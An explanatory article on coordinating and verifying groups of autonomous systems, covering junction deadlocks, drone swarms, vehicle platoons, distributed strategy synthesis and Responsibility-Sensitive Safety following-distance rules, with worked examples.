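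Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes several layers of safeguards and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, since each has holes. *ARC* (2026) argues that a benchmark such as ASIMOV-Agentic is necessary but does not cover what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The rules for the same model could reasonably differ between a warehouse and a hospital ward.

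The benchmark results might suggest wider uses than the current terms allow. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which documents the model that halts a robot when people come close, forbids customers to use the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transportation. A developer therefore could not use it to decide whether a driverless car should pull over after a collision.

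## What changes when several autonomous systems act together?

A driverless car can pass every test on its own and still get stuck when it meets other cars with the same rules, whether those rules come from formulas, recordings or plain English. Suppose four cars reach a four-way stop at the same moment, one on each road. The usual rule for a tie is to give way to the car on the right. Every car has another on its right, so under this rule all four wait indefinitely. Sifakis and Harel use this deadlock to illustrate how a system of dozens of agents spread over a large area can behave in unwanted ways even if each agent is safe when considered separately.

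When four cars reach a four-way junction together and each yields to the car on its right, none of them moves. Each car satisfies its own specification, □(car waiting on the right → ¬enter), but together they violate the requirement that whenever cars are waiting at the junction, one of them eventually crosses. Tests with three cars would not reveal the problem, because one road would be empty and the car with that road on its right would go first.

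Human drivers end the deadlock at a four-way junction by waving or creeping forward. Designers could add a tie-break, such as letting the northbound car go first, but every car would need the same one. If one manufacturer favours the northbound car and another the eastbound car, two cars may enter together, or all four may keep waiting. Designers therefore have to choose the tie-break for the junction as a whole, even though each car carries it out separately.

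### Requirements on a swarm

Swarm robotics uses large numbers of fairly simple robots, an approach modelled on social insects. Engineers program the individual robots, and the swarm's behaviour results from how the robots interact with one another and their surroundings.

Ten drones searching a field might have to stay in radio contact, so that a message from any drone can reach all the others, by relay if necessary. If the designers give each drone the rule "always keep at least one other drone within 50 metres", the drones could obey it by splitting into five pairs and flying off in five directions, which would break the network into five pieces. Keeping the network connected requires a chain of short links between every two drones. A drone that senses only its nearest neighbours cannot check this, because it depends on the whole swarm.

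Engineers therefore need a specification for the swarm as well as rules for its members. They can use the specification to check whether the rules work, and testers can measure the swarm's behavior against it.

Systems can also fail as a group without interacting directly, if they depend on the same limited resource. During San Francisco's power cut, many Waymo cars sent requests for remote confirmation. Each request was reasonable, but the staff could not answer them all promptly.

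### Joining and leaving

Some groups change while they operate. *Adaptation Strategy Planning for Collaborative Cyber-Physical Systems Using Goal Models* (Daun, Tenbergen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a platoon, a line of vehicles that drive fast and close together on a highway to save fuel. Vehicles join and leave because they have different destinations, and they may come from different manufacturers. With five manufacturers, a platoon of ten vehicles has 5¹⁰ (nearly 10 million) possible line-ups.

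A vehicle's duties also depend on its place in the line. If the first vehicle takes an exit, the second has to become the leader. Sifakis and Harel put platoons in their hardest class of architecture, because the number of members, their locations and their roles can all change. Systems with a fixed number of parts in fixed places, such as a building's heating controls, are at the other end of the scale.

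Verifying a platoon of five vehicles does not guarantee that a platoon of six will behave correctly. No algorithm can determine, for every system with a variable number of members, whether a property holds at all sizes, even if each member has only finitely many states. Sifakis and Harel conclude that formal verification of the global properties of autonomous systems is not feasible. This goes further than the mathematical result, which still allows proofs about particular systems.

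### Goals for the fleet and goals for each robot

A decentralised group has no manager that checks whether the group is meeting its goals. Daun and colleagues therefore want designers to define those goals during development and build them into the members. They use two linked goal models, one for the network and one for each type of system in it. The links record which network goals depend on which individual goals. Designers then plan how the group should adapt:

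1. They draw first versions of both models, which may still contradict each other.
2. They list the outside conditions that matter, such as the number of jobs waiting, and the resources of each system, such as battery charge.
3. They link each network goal to the individual goals that contribute to it.
4. They write scenarios in which conditions change step by step, and note which goals are active at each step.
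5. They use the scenarios to add, relax or remove goals.
6. They collect goals that fit together into strategies, and state the conditions under which each strategy applies.

Their main example is a fleet of transport robots in a factory, with one strategy for normal operation and one for busy periods.

| Goal | Standard mode | Peak mode |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet: greatest difference between the robots' daily distances | 500 m | 800 m |
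| Robot: battery level | 40–60% | 30–80% |

Robots that travel similar distances wear at similar rates, so mechanics can service them all in one visit. Keeping the charge within a narrow range makes the batteries last longer. Every morning, all the machines start up and need material at once. The plant manager can switch the fleet to peak mode beforehand so the robots can charge to 80%.

The robots divide the work without a dispatcher. In one strategy that Daun and colleagues suggest for standard mode, a robot takes a job if and only if three conditions hold. It can finish on time, its battery will be between 40% and 60% afterwards, and no other robot would do more to keep the distances even. These conditions are sensible for each robot, but they can leave a job undone. Here is an invented case with a 200-metre job that either robot could finish on time:

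| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered today | 4,000 m | 4,200 m |
| Battery after the job | 35% | 50% |
| Distance above the lowest in the fleet after the job | 0 m | 400 m |
| Decision | Declines, because its battery would be too low | Declines, because A would keep the distances more even |

Robot B could have done the job within the 500-metre limit. Peak mode would let A take it, but a single job does not trigger peak mode. Designers could correct the rule by having each robot compare itself only with robots that can take the job. They might discover the problem while writing scenarios in step 4, if they happened to combine a low battery with a short distance.

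Industry partners used the method to build a prototype robot fleet, and most of the practitioners who discussed it found the goal models useful. But Daun and colleagues developed the method with these robots in mind and report no measurements of its benefits. Engineers working on a conveyor-belt system preferred to start from scenarios, and automotive engineers wanted more scenarios alongside the goals.

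### Why no program can plan for every team

Goal models help people reason about a group, while in synthesis a program would compute the members' strategies from a specification. For a single system and a specification in linear temporal logic, synthesis may take a very long time but always gives an answer. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1990 that when several systems observe different things, no program can give the right answer in every case.

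Coordination is difficult because each system has to act on its own observations. The proof resembles questioning two witnesses in separate rooms. The specification requires two processes to output successive steps of a computer program. The environment tells each process which step to output, and neither process can observe the other's instruction. If both output the same step, their answers must match. If one outputs the next step, its answer must follow correctly from the other's. Since neither process can detect which comparison applies, they can pass every time only by outputting the steps the program really takes.

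The specification can then add that neither process may ever output a final step. Suitable strategies exist exactly when the program runs forever, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program runs forever. A synthesis tool that worked for every team would provide such a method, so no such tool can exist.

Some arrangements of processes avoid this problem, but the computation can still be impractically large. Finkbeiner and Passing (2022), in *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness (Full Version)*, describe the complexity as non-elementary, meaning that no fixed stack of exponentials, such as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, bounds the running time.

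### Strategies with nothing to regret

Computing one strategy at a time would be much easier, but a single member can rarely guarantee what the team has to achieve, because the other members could always ruin it. Damm and Finkbeiner, in *Does It Pay to Extend the Perimeter of a World Model?*, introduced a weaker standard called remorsefree dominance. Let γ be a complete record of everything outside a process's control. Strategy s dominates strategy t if, for every γ,

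s satisfies the specification, or t violates it.

A dominant strategy violates the specification only in circumstances where every alternative would also violate it. A best-effort strategy only needs to have no strictly better alternative, so one exists even where no strategy is dominant.

In *Automatic Compositional Synthesis of Distributed Systems*, Damm and Finkbeiner used dominant strategies to build distributed systems one process at a time. For safety properties, dominant strategies for two processes together form a dominant strategy for the pair. The combined strategy therefore guarantees the specification if any strategy for the pair can.

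A safety violation becomes unavoidable at a particular step. For example, suppose two delivery vehicles must never be in a narrow passage together. If they end up there together when a better pair of strategies would have kept them apart, there was a first step at which the violation became unavoidable. At least one vehicle made a wrong move at that step when it had a better alternative, so its strategy was not dominant.

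### Two processes that wait for each other

Liveness properties have no such step, so dominant strategies can fail when combined. In an example from Finkbeiner and Passing, two processes must each eventually send a message (◇m₁ ∧ ◇m₂). The table shows the result for two strategies of process 1.

| | Process 2 sends at some point | Process 2 never sends |
|---|---|---|
| Send at once | satisfied | violated |
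| Wait for the other message, then send | satisfied | violated |

The two strategies have the same results, and no strategy could do better, so both are dominant. The same holds for process 2. But if both processes wait, neither ever sends anything, and the fault could fairly be placed on either one, as with the cars at the four-way stop.

An earlier remedy, bounded dominance, limits the number of steps a process may take without making progress. Finkbeiner and Passing object that somebody has to choose the limit. If it is too small, every strategy, even a bad one, counts as dominant, and if it is too large, the computation becomes infeasible.

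Their own remedy, delay-dominance, compares when strategies make progress. An automaton reads the trace and enters a "rejecting" state whenever part of the specification is still unfulfilled. Strategy s delay-dominates t if each rejecting state that s causes is matched by one that t causes at the same step or later, so s must not leave work unfinished after t has finished.

Suppose process 2's message arrives at step 5. If process 1 has already sent its message, its last rejecting state is at step 5. If it waited, it can reply only at step 6, which causes one more rejecting state. Sending at once has no rejecting state to match this extra one, so waiting is not delay-dominant. If process 2's message never arrives, both strategies cause rejecting states forever, and each rejecting state of one is matched by one of the other. Sending at once is therefore delay-dominant even though it can fail.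 Two processes that both send at once satisfy the specification.

Delay-dominant strategies combine correctly for safety properties and many liveness properties. If a strategy is not delay-dominant, the automaton must make this detectable after finitely many steps. Synthesis stays in the same complexity class as for a single system. However, the result depends on which automaton represents the formula, and some achievable specifications have no delay-dominant strategy. Finkbeiner and Passing found that this rarely happens with automata from standard tools.

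Delay-dominance does not determine when a car should enter a four-way stop. Unlike sending a message early, which does no harm, driving into a junction early can cause a crash, so the right moment depends on what the other cars are about to do.

### What a car must know about its neighbour

Damm, Finkbeiner and Rakow (2016), in *What You Really Need To Know About Your Neighbor*, examine this dependence with two cars side by side on a highway. The car on the left has to reach the next exit, and the other car is in the lane it needs. In a simplified version with time for one change of speed, the results are as follows:

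| Car's action | Neighbour speeds up | Neighbour keeps its speed | Neighbour slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | blocked | can change lanes | can change lanes |
| Keep speed | can change lanes | blocked | can change lanes |
| Slow down | can change lanes | can change lanes | blocked |

Every action fails in one case where the others succeed, so the car has no dominant strategy. Damm and Finkbeiner proved that a dominant strategy exists exactly when there is a single weakest assumption about the environment that guarantees success. Here, speeding up works if the neighbour doesn't speed up, and slowing down works if the neighbour doesn't slow down, but neither assumption is weaker than the other.

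If the car knows its neighbour's next move in time, it can choose a different one. The car needs this advance knowledge, but the neighbour can still speed up, slow down or do neither.

Damm and colleagues represent this knowledge as an assumption tree, which branches at each step into the futures the car must be able to tell apart. Their algorithm computes the most general tree, to leave the neighbour as much freedom as possible. The algorithm works through the systems in order of importance. A less important system must fit the assumptions of a more important one, but it gives up its own goals only when the more important goals can't be met otherwise.

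In their method, the car works out its neighbour's plans by simulating its own copy of the neighbour's strategy, not by receiving messages. A fleet operator could arrange this for its own vehicles, but rival manufacturers may not want to share their software. No such copy exists for a human driver, whose turn signal gives the car only part of what it needs to know.

The order in which engineers build the parts can also provide the missing knowledge. *Dependency-based Compositional Synthesis (Full Version)* (Finkbeiner and Passing, 2020) describes a car whose acceleration unit has no dominant strategy, because the gearing unit might respond wrongly at one moment and correctly at another. The gearing unit's dominant strategy is always to choose the correct gear after a change in speed. If a program computes that strategy first, the acceleration unit can rely on it and has a strategy certain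 to succeed. A prototype clearly outperformed BoSy, an existing synthesis tool, on larger systems.

### A shared rule for following distance

Cars that cannot know one another's strategies can still rely on shared assumptions about how other drivers will behave. This is the idea behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the driving rules that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated into deontic logic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed RSS at Mobileye as an interpretation of the legal duty of care, and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They point out that a car surrounded by highway traffic cannot guarantee that no other car will hit it, so they aim for a car that never causes an accident, provided that others stay within reasonable limits.

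The simplest rule is about not hitting the car in front. It assumes that the leader may brake suddenly, but not harder than a stated limit. The minimum safe distance is

d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_own) − v_f² / (2·b_lead))

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the time before the rear car starts to brake. During that time it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_own, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most b_lead.

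Take two cars travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_own = 4 and b_lead = 8, all three in metres per second squared:

- During the response time, the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
- It then needs 21² / (2 × 4) = 55.125 metres to stop.
- The front car stops in 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres.

The safe distance is 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres, or about 40.4. This is close to the 40 metres that the common two-second rule would give, but it depends heavily on the assumptions:

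| Change to the assumptions | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The leader brakes by at most 4 m/s² | 15.4 m |
| The leader could stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| The follower may manage only 2 m/s² | 95.5 m |

When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response, which is to begin braking at b_own or harder within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it may not set off until the gap is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that does this never hits the one in front, as long as the front car doesn't exceed its braking limit or reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) provides a machine-checked proof, which also covers cars driving towards each other in the same lane, where both have to brake.

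The proof works for a line of any length, because a car can deal with each of its neighbours separately and obey the strictest limit. It can do this because the rule makes only the rear car responsible. If a front car also had to speed up when someone approached quickly from behind, a car in the middle might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. RSS therefore shows that engineers can verify some global properties, despite Sifakis and Harel's general conclusion. But avoiding collisions is a safety property, so cars can satisfy it without making progress, for example if four of them wait forever at a junction.

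### Unknown brakes and icy roads

The main criticism of RSS is that a car does not have the true values to put in the formula. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) points out that new tyres or upgraded brakes may let the leader stop faster than expected. The follower's own brakes may have overheated or got wet in a puddle. After snow, the leader may brake on a cleared strip while the follower's wheels are on ice a little to one side.

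A car that assumed the worst about everything would have to leave very large gaps. The distances below are some of those that Koopman and colleagues calculated for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). Braking is given as a fraction of g, the acceleration due to gravity.

| Leader's braking | Follower manages at least 0.6g | At least 0.3g | At least 0.05g (ice) |
|---|---|---|---|
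| Up to 0.5g | 8.8 m | 68.2 m | 663.5 m |
| Up to 1g | 40.5 m | 100.1 m | 695.3 m |
| Over 1g | 72.4 m | 131.9 m | 727.2 m |

They also found a gap in the formula, which compares only where the two cars stop. Suppose a follower travelling at 30 metres per second reacts instantly and brakes at 10 metres per second squared, while a leader travelling at 20 metres per second brakes at 4. The follower would stop in 45 metres and the leader in 50, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the follower starts out faster, so it would hit the leader unless it started at least 8.3 metres behind. The original proof had assumed that the follower has the weaker brakes. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover followers with stronger brakes.

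Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already acknowledged that the rear car cannot know how hard the front car can brake. If it assumed no limit, it would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, and normal traffic would be impossible. They want regulators to set reasonable values that differ for wet or icy roads and for human and robotic drivers. These values would determine what each driver may assume, and therefore who is responsible for a crash. A front car with unusually good brakes could still brake harder than the official limit, and they accept that an accident could then happen.

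Koopman and colleagues, whose work Intel funded, suggest dividing a car's operational design domain into many small ones, such as "flat, dry highway" and "hill with ice patches". Engineers can then prove a following distance safe within each domain, which allows short gaps on dry roads and long ones on ice. The car switches domains as conditions change, or in advance. For example, it could switch to the icy domain before a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if its sensors have not detected ice. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has recognised its situation correctly and chosen the right domain.

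### Robots and human drivers on the same road

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) relies on all road users keeping to its assumptions, but human drivers haven't agreed to do so. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, compares a reckless cut-in by another vehicle to a comet hitting the road. In both cases, a car following RSS still has a collision, though it is not responsible for it.

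Proper responses are also riskier in mixed traffic. According to the same introduction, they can be harsh because they put safety above comfort and fuel consumption. If a robotic car brakes hard, the person driving behind it has to react in time. For a human follower with a response time of 1.5 seconds, and with the other numbers unchanged, the formula gives a safe distance of 73.4 metres at 20 metres per second. A driver who keeps to the two-second rule would be 33 metres too close. Under RSS, that driver would be responsible for a collision, but the robotic car's passengers could still be injured.

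Designers can't solve this by making robotic cars as cautious as possible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that very defensive driving confuses human drivers and blocks traffic. If a car changed lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust their speed, it might never find a gap in a busy city.

*ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating difficult test scenarios, treats the caution built into RSS distances as desirable on the road but unhelpful in testing. A scene can violate these distances while a collision is still physically avoidable, and such scenes are valuable tests. The method therefore uses a version of the distances based on physical limits and searches for scenes in which a car could avoid a collision but its software fails to do so.

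*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that RSS cannot prevent a rear-end collision if the car fails to detect the vehicle ahead.

*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the rules to driving functions that run outside the vehicle. The car and a remote computer must then act together before the car can respond to other road users. If the connection added half a second to the response time in the 40.4-metre example, the safe distance would increase to 56.5 metres.
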